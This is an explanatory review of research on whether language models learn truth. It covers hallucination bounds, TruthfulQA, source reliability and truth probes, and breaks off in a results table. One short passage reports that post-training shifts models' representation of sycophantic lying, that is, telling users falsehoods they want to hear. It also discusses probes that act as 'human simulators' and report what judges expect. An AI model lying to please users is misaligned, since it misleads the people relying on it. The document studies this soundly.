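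How common an error is also matters a great deal. In a test with coherent errors, models of 3.5 million parameters favored the false answer in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. (Each problem had only one false answer, so the pairwise test is fair.) When there were four different random errors for every correct solution, the errors still held most of the probability, but the correct answer got more than the 20% that frequency alone would give it. Models of 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% on problems where all the solutions were equally long.

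One coherent false rule did lose to the correct answer. It added a constant to the first product in a derivation and left the remaining steps correct. The correct answer scored 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which features of a false rule allow it to compete with the truth.

The first version of Krestnikov's paper made a bolder claim, that the preference for truth grows as the false system becomes more complicated. Its main evidence came from corpora that applied one of several false rules at random. Going from one false rule to two raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the true version from 47% to 79%. When Krestnikov added together the probabilities of all the possible errors, that share went from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the jump came from mass splitting, in which the false answers divide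 the probability among themselves.

A second experiment failed in a similar way. It used one false rule with between 1 and 64 stored constants. When the correct answer was compared only with the single error in the corpus, its share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the rule grew longer. When it was compared with all possible errors, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, along with the claims that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance and that models of every size prefer truth. These results count against the third premise of the compression argument as an explanation. Whether the model can predict an error seems to matter much more than how many bits it takes to store one.

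These findings come from a preprint by a single author, who makes no claims about commercial models. His largest model is far smaller than those, and nearly all the texts are synthetic mathematics. The network's design may also matter, because a 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 scored only 51.2% against random errors. The only test on ordinary prose used Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such as changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they didn't favour truth over consistent falsehood outside algebra either. Random swaps allow too many false versions to count, so they can't provide a fair comparison.

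The old doctrine about ulcers had both advantages, since a model could predict "acid" from the question alone and "acid" was also far more common than "bacteria". If Krestnikov's results carry over, learning to predict the medical texts of 1950 would not weaken the doctrine. But real texts differ importantly from his corpora because they contain clues about which writers are reliable.

### Facts that follow no rule

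Algebra is a favorable case for the compression argument because its truths follow from rules, but many facts don't. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They call such facts arbitrary because nothing in the training texts determines whether an unseen one is true. A true report of a lunch is no shorter than a false one, so compression doesn't favor it.

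Kalai and Vempala prove that a language model that predicts well must state some arbitrary falsehoods even if every text in its corpus is true. They call these plausible but false pieces of information hallucinations. Their proof applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if pieces of information to which it gives a certain probability occur, on average, that often in text. A model that matches its corpus perfectly is calibrated.

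If each text in a corpus reports one real lunch, and half the texts report a lunch that no other text mentions, then about half of the next reports will be of new lunches. This is the Good–Turing estimate of how much is still unseen, and it works for any distribution. A calibrated model therefore has to reserve about half its probability for lunches it has never read about. It can't tell which of these took place, and vastly more of them didn't than did, so nearly all the reserved probability goes to false reports.

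In the simplest version of the theorem, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training texts,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of texts and MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Miscalibration is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

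Suppose the corpus has a million texts, 500,000 of which describe lunches that appear only once, and there are a million possible false lunches for every real one. Then MF is 0.5, the third term is 300 / 1,000,000 = 0.0003 and the last is 7 / 1,000 = 0.007. For a perfectly calibrated model the bound is 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 49% of its lunch reports will be false. If only 10,000 lunches appeared once, MF would be 0.01 and the bound would drop to about 0.3%.

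The theorem thus covers fewer errors than the paper's title might suggest. Published articles, for example, usually appear in many places, such as reference lists, indexes and their authors' websites, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that no statistical law forces models to invent references. They say the same of errors about systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523. Both kinds of error need another explanation, such as too little capacity in the network.

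The proof also makes several simplifying assumptions: each text contains at most one fact, the model writes without a prompt, unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, and writers are expected to mention each unseen fact equally often. *Innovation* (2026) examines what happens without the last assumption. One of the error terms then grows with the number of texts, and for a large enough corpus the bound no longer rules anything out. *Innovation* also derives other lower bounds that complement Kalai and Vempala's.

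A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) deliberately moved probability towards facts the model had learned well, and the model then hallucinated less. Post-training appears to have a similar effect. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's curves for GPT-4, which show that the model was close to calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This form of post-training also served to reduce hallucination. A model could also say that it doesn't know, but the usual way of grading models rewards guessing.

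Even when its training corpus contains no errors, a model can predict text accurately and still make false statements about arbitrary facts. For example, it learns what reports of what people ate for lunch look like and how much they vary, and it reproduces both.

### Misconceptions and the size of the model

Popular misconceptions appear repeatedly in training texts. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law, conspiracies and superstition. The questions were meant to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are probable in the training texts. If models learn what people write, models that predict text better should produce more of these falsehoods.

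This happened with the models of 2021. GPT-3's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror changed with the model's size. The smallest version's answer was that you smash a mirror, a middle-sized version's was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest version's was that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, had the best result of any model, with 58% of its answers truthful. A person with internet access scored 94%.

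The scoring complicates this result, because "no comment" counted as truthful and small models often gave answers that said very little. But the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a vague answer wasn't an option. Lin and colleagues had also dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right during testing, which lowered its score. They hadn't used GPT-Neo/J to filter the questions, however, and its larger versions did worse too.

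The strangeness of the questions might have caused the errors instead. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question so that it kept its form but became ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these controls in every model family. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The errors therefore seem to have come mostly from the content of the questions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models had learned only the form of an answer, since they had also learned what people commonly say about subjects such as mirrors.

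The trend with size has since reversed. In 2025 the TruthfulQA team reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the highest scores now often came from the most capable models. Post-training explains part of the change, because base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. But larger base models also seemed to do better than smaller ones, so pretraining must have contributed. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families and found that higher reasoning scores went with lower truthfulness scores below about 3.5 billion parameters, and with higher ones above that. The threshold is uncertain (95% interval 2.9 to 13.4 billion) and differs between families. Size alone can't explain the results, since the GPT-3 model that gave the answer about bad luck had 175 billion parameters.

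This reversal is weaker evidence for truth-tracking than it may seem. Lin and colleagues chose questions whose correct answers generally have reliable public sources, such as Wikipedia pages. A larger model may have learned from those pages that the mirror story is a superstition, in which case it is repeating the consensus of reference works instead of the popular one. Its training data may also have included the benchmark's own questions and answers.

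### What current models get wrong

TruthfulQA scores need careful interpretation because the form of an answer can reveal whether it is correct. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The TruthfulQA team replaced that version with one that offers one true and one false answer. They found that models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that the models hadn't exploited the weakness much.

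The new version has a milder form of the same problem. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a basic classifier on six features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Negation helped most, which is partly legitimate because the right reply to a question about a myth is often "no". They then wrote new pairs in which the true answer was a bare assertion and the false one was longer, hedged and opened with a negation, and the classifier got every pair wrong.

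More elaborate classifiers, which used the internal activations of language models, also did poorly on the reversed pairs. One that used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, picked the true answer in 26.7% of them, compared with 63.4% of naturally written pairs. After Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs from its training data, it scored 45.0% on the reversed pairs. These classifiers were trained on TruthfulQA's answers, and several had partly learned surface cues, such as negation and length, instead of truth. That doesn't mean a chatbot answers the questions this way. When the researchers scored 14 open models on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, the ranking stayed close to the original.

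Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models the TruthfulQA team tested for its 2025 report, probably at about the human level. Newer scores are harder to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues note that in May 2026 the top TruthfulQA score on the llm-stats leaderboard was 66.9%, for Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. That model is a poor guide to what the most capable systems can do, because it has only 8 billion parameters.

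Studies of particular myths differ by subject on whether people or models are more often wrong. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested myths from a well-known book that debunks them, such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained, and found that people were more likely than models to accept them. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found the opposite for autism, where models gave wrong answers 44.8% of the time and people 36.2%.

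The models did better than people on autism myths that the scientific literature has often refuted, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, but people did better on questions about what autistic people feel and can do, such as whether they lack empathy. About a fifth of the participants had a close relationship with an autistic person, so some of them could draw on experience as well as reading. This is roughly what we would expect if models reject a myth when enough of their training texts contradict it.

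## How a model can infer reliability from surrounding text

In most of Krestnikov's corpora, right and wrong solutions had the same format, so nothing before the first error showed whether a solution was right or wrong. Ordinary text contains more clues. A web page that calls the moon landing a hoax may well go on to call the Earth flat, and an encyclopedia entry on the moon landing almost certainly won't. A model that can tell the two kinds of page apart will predict both better than a model that uses the same overall frequencies for each. Estimating how reliable a text is can therefore help a model predict it.

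If careful writers are right more often than careless ones and also write in a recognizable way, the form of a text is evidence about its truth. Learning discourse structure and learning truth can therefore overlap.

### Whether false claims cluster

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones. They checked it on news articles in which annotators had labeled each event by whether it happened. Among the 71,274 events with a definite label, from 2,913 articles, the annotators marked 2.09% as not having happened. If such events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have that label about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, roughly twice as high. The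 share of such events also varied 23% more between articles than chance would produce.

These figures, however, measure denied events rather than false claims. The labels come from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators were told to judge each event from the text alone. They marked an event as not having happened if the text denied it. An accurate report that two leaders did not meet and did not sign a treaty would contain two such events and no falsehood. The figures therefore show that denials cluster. Falsehoods plausibly cluster too, since some websites specialize in conspiracy theories, but this corpus is poor evidence for that.

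### What a model gains by sorting texts

If the hypothesis is right, a model can lower its loss by inferring whether a text is true. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the reduction for a very simple kind of text. Each text names two subjects, each followed by an attribute, for example "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct in a fraction ρ of the texts, and both are drawn at random from a list of |A| attributes in the rest.

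Suppose a model has memorized the right attributes and must predict the second one in a text. If it ignores the first pair, its best strategy is to give the right attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the list. For a long list, its loss is −log ρ on a true text and −log((1 − ρ)/|A|) on a false one. The average is

$$L_{\text{ignore}} = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) + (1-\rho)\log|A|$$

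A model that uses the first pair to work out whether the text is true can do better. On a true text it gives the right attribute a probability of 1 and has no loss. On a false text it can only guess, which costs log|A|. Its average loss is therefore

$$L_{\text{infer}} = (1-\rho)\log|A|$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$L_{\text{ignore}} - L_{\text{infer}} = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho) = H_2(\rho)$$

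This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability ρ. With logarithms to base 2, the savings in bits are:

| Share of true texts | Saving on a true text | Saving on a false text | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.014 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Inferring a text's reliability reduces average loss most when true and false texts are equally common. When 99% of texts are true, about four fifths of the reduction comes from the rare false ones, where the model avoids assigning a high probability to the right answer. So the loss rewards a model for giving true continuations in true texts and something else in false ones, not for stating truths everywhere.

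The calculation also makes sorting unrealistically easy. True texts in this world contain no errors, so a single wrong attribute proves that a text is false. In real texts, careful writers make mistakes and conspiracy theorists get many ordinary facts right, so one claim is much weaker evidence about the next.

### How a one-layer model does it

Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small transformers on texts of this kind. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose attention layers let the computation at one position in a text use information from earlier positions. The smallest model had one attention layer, followed by normalization, which rescales each vector of activations to a standard length.

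In the simplest version, the trained weights show how the model tells true texts from false ones. It retrieves the first subject's usual attribute and subtracts the attribute given in the text. The two largely cancel out if they match, but otherwise both remain and make the resulting vector longer.

To see why normalization matters, suppose the part of the vector that predicts the second attribute has length 1, and a mismatch adds a part of length 2 at right angles to it (the numbers are made up). The whole vector has length 1 after a match and √5, or about 2.24, after a mismatch. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 keeps the predictive part at length 1 after a match but shrinks it to about 0.45 after a mismatch. A longer predictive part gives larger scores and so sharper probabilities, which makes the model more confident about the second attribute when the first one was right. Ravfogel and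 colleagues prove that a weighted sum of this model's activations at the first attribute can separate true from false texts with normalization but not without it.

Training had two phases. In a version with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true texts, the model memorized the right attributes within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, and at first gave them a probability close to 1 even in false texts. Its activations began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the probability it gave the right attribute in false texts fell at around the same time. A higher share of true texts delayed this second phase, as would be expected because recognizing false texts then improves the model's predictions less overall. The second phase still occurred with 99.9% true texts, but not when every text was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences,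 either both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

The researchers then looked for similar behavior in pretrained models. They had Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the right answer was 4.55 times less probable than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true sentences from false ones tended to make the right answer more probable again. This fits the hypothesis, but every sentence was about languages, so the experiment doesn't show that an error about languages would make right answers about medicine less probable.

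In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from many points in training, the two phases overlapped. Between steps 5,000 and 80,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 43.5% to 82.2%. Its extra uncertainty after false sentences roughly doubled over the same period, then grew by about another quarter by the end of training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization separated true from false in this model, and they present their mechanism as only one way the separation could arise.

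In the simple texts, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject in training. A model trained on the medical literature of 1950 would memorize "acid" as the cause of ulcers. If the same mechanism applied, the model would treat a paper that blamed bacteria as a false text and become less confident about the standard medical claims that came after it.

### Truthful personas

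The simple texts have no style, so the small models could judge them only by their facts. An earlier proposal also uses style. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suppose that truthful sources, such as health agencies and good newspapers, share recognizable features, which might include formal writing or agreement on certain facts. They call a group of sources that share such features a persona. A model could infer which persona a prompt resembles and continue the text accordingly.

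They first tested this on Alpaca, a chat-style model from 2023. Before the model began answering a TruthfulQA question, a probe on its activations could predict whether the answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 65% on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, which is better than guessing. But many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have detected the false assumption or the style of the question.

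Joshi and colleagues next trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Human judges rated 31.7% of its answers as truthful before this training and 58.0% after it. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 6.7%. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so they argue that the training made the model adopt a persona it had already learned. Training on ordinary trivia produced no such gain. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the model might have learned to give that answer instead. The effect of false answers carried over more clearly than that of true ones to 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions. Training on false answers lowered the score from 54.2% to 30.7%, while training on true answers raised it only to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

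In a third experiment, the researchers controlled the training data. They trained small transformers on equations by fictional authors, with the author's name at the start of each equation. Each of four operation symbols had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one corpus, two authors used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and a third used them at most 20% of the time. In another, each of these authors was reliable on only two symbols, with little overlap between authors. Both corpora also included newcomers who used only three of the symbols, and the researchers tested what the models would predict when newcomers used the fourth.

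In the corpus with consistently reliable authors, the model favored the true answer about a fourth symbol for a newcomer who had been right about the other three, and the false answer for one who had been wrong about them. In the other corpus, it favored the false answer even for the newcomer with the good record. The established author most like that newcomer was wrong about the fourth symbol. A good record on three symbols therefore counted as evidence about the fourth only because the corpus contained authors who were reliable on all four.

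Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the activations, regardless of which one the author was likely to give. The model seems to have computed both and then selected one. If large models work this way, post-training on honest answers may change which answer a model selects without teaching it new facts.

### Formal style and trusted sources

Style also affects which of two conflicting facts a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting biographies in different styles. They trained Llama 2 7B on both versions and checked which version's facts the model gave a higher probability. The newspaper version won 63.9% of comparisons with novels and 60.7% of comparisons with social media, but was even with scientific reports. Text with good spelling won 59.5% of comparisons with badly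 spelled text.

The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the match between training and test sentences doesn't explain it. Among the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size, reaching 77.3% in the 6.9-billion-parameter version.

A model can also learn to trust a source that has no distinctive style. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. The first stage included statements that matched invented names to famous people, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and answers to questions about those names. Each statement began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Statements with the first tag always fitted the answers, so the answers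 about xyz would describe a queen, while statements with the second tag never did.

The second stage contained statements about new names, but no questions. When the researchers then asked about these names, the model relied more on statements with the reliable tag, so the earlier training had changed how much it learned from new text. The difference was small but statistically significant. A partial explanation is that the first stage had moved the weights to a point where fitting a statement with the reliable tag also improved the answers to related questions. When asked directly who a name stood for, however, the model did best on statements with a tag it had not seen before, and this result remains unexplained.

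These experiments used small models and invented data. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 newer open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on conflicting information within a prompt. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, and attributed one or both to invented sources. Every model favored a table with a source over one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. Memories of particular newspapers can't explain this, because the newspapers didn't exist. But all 13 models had been through post-training, so the preference may not come from pretraining.

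Explicitly asking a model to judge its sources may add little. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, first rated the trustworthiness of the documents it had retrieved. Its TruthfulQA score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### What happens when reliable-looking texts are wrong together

Li and colleagues found that their model estimated a text's reliability by how well it agreed with the rest of the training data. They invented two groups of newspapers that contradicted each other about the same people. For some of these people, neutral texts supported the first group over the second by nine to one. The model came to favor the first group's version even for people who appeared in no neutral texts. When neutral texts supported both groups equally, it had almost no preference. It also learned to prefer one set of issues of the same newspaper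 when the only clue was whether the volume number was below 1,000.

Li and colleagues also undid the preference for formal style. The preference for newspapers disappeared when neutral texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when neutral texts supported novels by nine to one. They did this in further training after pretraining, so they haven't shown directly that pretraining produces the original preference in the same way. But the results suggest that a model treats formal style as a sign of reliability only when formal texts agree with most of the others.

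A source's good reputation can outweigh the evidence in a particular case. In one version of the tag experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags a reliable guide for only 95% of names. Statements that had the good tag but contradicted the answers then influenced the model more than statements that had the bad tag but matched the answers. The good tag was reliable only in the sense that its statements usually agreed with the answers in the training data, so if those answers had been false, the same procedure would have trained the model to rely on false statements.

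Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source, even though repetition adds no evidence. Further training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

These findings suggest that a model trained on the medical texts of the 1940s and 1950s would become more confident that acid causes ulcers if it estimated reliability from style, agreement or past record. It would rate the journals highly because they were formal, agreed with each other about acid and were presumably right about much else in medicine. The few papers that mentioned bacteria came from the same literature, so style would hardly set them apart. Palmer's negative study would have looked at least as reliable as Freedberg and Barron's small one.

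A model that infers reliability can still do better than one that follows the majority. Suppose 900 casual web pages say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and 100 reference works call this a superstition. A model that follows overall frequency will give the superstition 90% of the probability. A model that has learned to recognize reference works can give the correct answer whenever the prompt resembles one, and post-training can make it do so more generally. This might explain part of the improvement on TruthfulQA, since reference works answer most of its questions correctly. But this works only if some recognizable group of writers is right. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that fits what most experts in a field agree on. They say that, on their hypothesis, truthfulness wouldn't extend to subjects on which the training data contains no true statements.

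The ulcer case is harder because the true answer was in the literature, but with no visible sign that it was reliable. A model could have given it more weight only if its supporters had a better record on other questions, or if other texts exposed a flaw in the case against it, such as Palmer's choice of stain. A current model can easily learn to reject the old theory because today's corpora contain many sentences that call it a mistake, but those sentences exist because new evidence from patients had already changed the experts' minds.

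## Whether models represent truth internally

A model that gives a false answer may still represent the true one. In the small transformers that Joshi and colleagues trained, for example, probes could recover both the true and the false result of an equation. Large models might also contain more accurate information than their answers do, and researchers have used truth probes to look for it.

### How to build and score a truth probe

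A researcher starts with statements whose truth she knows, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". She runs each one through the model and saves the activations from one layer at one token, often the last. Each statement becomes a list of numbers, x, typically several thousand long. A linear probe turns the list into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} x + b)$$

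Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b, but not the language model, until true statements score high and false ones score low. If we picture each statement as a point in space, θ is a direction, and the score depends on how far the point lies along that direction.

The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. A common measure is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false statement outscored every true one.

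A high AUC shows that a probe can use the activations to separate true statements from false ones, but the probe may be detecting something other than truth, and the model may not use that information to answer questions. For example, a city and its country tend to appear together in texts, so a probe could score well on statements about cities by detecting that association. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can also learn the task from its training examples without revealing what the model represents. Researchers therefore test probes on subjects and sentence types missing from the training examples, and some alter the activations to see whether the model's output changes.

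### Searching for truth without labels

Labels come from people, who can be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they made one text that answers yes and one that answers no. From the activations of each "yes" text they subtracted the average for all "yes" texts, and they did the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe wouldn't simply detect the words "yes" and "no". The probe gave the two texts scores of p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimized

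$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all the questions. The squared bracket measures consistency and is zero when the two scores add up to 1. On its own, it would let the probe give every text a score of 0.5. The other term measures confidence and prevents this, because it is zero only if one of the scores is zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

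Across ten sets of questions and five models, probes trained without labels averaged 71.2% correct, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop.

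A low loss doesn't establish that the probe has found truth. A probe with true and false reversed can reach an equally low loss, so in their tests Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. A probe that detected textual consensus instead of truth could do just as well on both terms of the loss. For example, a 1950 textbook that says acid causes ulcers also rejects the claim that it doesn't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that after the subtraction, the most prominent remaining difference between the texts may be something other than knowledge.

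### Why the word "not" misled early probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this method and Azaria and Mitchell's, which trains a probe with labels. The model was LLaMA 30B, according to Levinstein and Herrmann's summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Both methods failed to generalize in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, for instance, failed on statements containing "not".

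A probe that fails on negated statements could be detecting association between words rather than truth. "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both pair Paris with France. A probe that detects this association would get nearly every affirmative statement right and nearly every negated one wrong.

Marks and Tegmark tried to rule out such shortcuts in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their preferred probe uses a very simple direction, the average activations of the true statements minus the average activations of the false ones:

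$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly labeled over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Associations between cities and countries can't explain this accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes detected only probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Among negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability correlated at −0.89. Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets like this, so a truth probe that works on them must detect something other than probability.

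Marks and Tegmark then added the direction θ to the activations of false statements and asked the model to label each statement true or false. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. With a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. It scored 0.97 in the reverse test, where they subtracted θ from the activations of true statements. The model therefore seems to use this direction, or something close to it, when it judges statements. But a direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same tests, although it was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain this.

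In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave a fuller account of negation. They describe the activations for a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where μ is the average for statements of the same type, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, while t_P reverses when the sentence contains a negation.

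True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and a probe trained only on them will tend to learn this sum. Negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe separates them depends on the product of the two:

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative, so the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can isolate t_G and use it alone. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in several model families, in German, and in sentences with "and" and "or".

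Later work supports this account. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts had an AUC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but generalized well in the middle layers. In *Social Priors* (2026), the general direction t_G reached an AUC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements in Qwen3-32B, a larger open model. A suitable probe can thus work on both kinds of statement, at least for simple facts.

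It is less clear that one direction covers every kind of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that general truth directions coexist with others that work only for one domain, which would explain why some probes transfer widely and others fail. Post-training also moved the models' representation of sycophantic lying (telling users falsehoods they want to hear) further from those of other kinds of falsehood. The general directions failed to steer the models' behavior, whereas the direction Marks and Tegmark found changed their model's judgments of simple statements.

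### Truth or what a person would judge true

Levinstein and Herrmann also had a conceptual objection, which better handling of negation doesn't remove. They argue that even if a language model has beliefs, these methods are unlikely to measure them. A probe learns whatever separates its examples, and several properties may separate them equally well. Marks and Tegmark concede that they couldn't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Their check against probable text doesn't help, because a statement like "Paris is not in France" may contain a familiar pairing of words, but it is both false and widely disbelieved.

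Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made a distinction in 2021 that makes this objection more precise. They were looking for ways to extract a model's knowledge when people can't check its answers. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes it, a "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

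Training a probe on human labels may produce a human simulator, which predicts what people would say, instead of a direct translator, which reports what the model represents. Suppose a model trained on medical texts from before 1980 somehow represents bacteria as the main cause of ulcers, and a researcher in 1979 trains a probe on its activations with labels from doctors. The doctors are right on most medical questions, so both kinds of probe give the same answers to those. But the doctors label the acid theory of ulcers true, so the human simulator fits their labels better. The more such errors the labels contain, the more training favors the human simulator.

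Removing the doctors' mistakes from the training set would make the direct translator fit the labels only as well as the human simulator does. The method of Burns and colleagues doesn't favor the direct translator either, because it looks for consistent and confident answers, and a human judge's opinions can be both.

A direct translator might not report the truth, either. If the model represented acid as the cause of ulcers, a perfect reading of its activations would give the wrong answer. To show that models track truth, a researcher therefore has to show both that the probe reads the model correctly and that what the model represents depends on the facts.

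### Typos, odd word order and translation

If a model represents truth independently of form, it should still distinguish true statements from false ones when they contain a few typos. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using ten open models and four collections of statements. They added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated the statements, which reverses their truth value but leaves them grammatical.

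Earlier studies usually trained a probe on one kind of statement and tested it on another. When such a probe fails, the model may still separate true from false along a direction the probe never learned. Haller and colleagues instead trained a new probe on each altered version of the statements and tested it on statements with the same alteration. A drop in AUC then suggests that true and false statements have become harder to tell apart in the activations themselves. Negation caused no drop, which is further evidence that the early failures with "not" came from the probes.

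Other changes did lower AUC. To compare them, the researchers plotted AUC against each version's average perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average cross-entropy loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers fitted a straight line to the plot. A more negative slope means that AUC falls faster as perplexity rises. The slopes are on a standardized scale, so they don't show how many points of AUC a model lost.

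The table gives the slopes for a set of simple true and false statements. The last column comes from asking each model whether a statement was correct and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers.

| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Model's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
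| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
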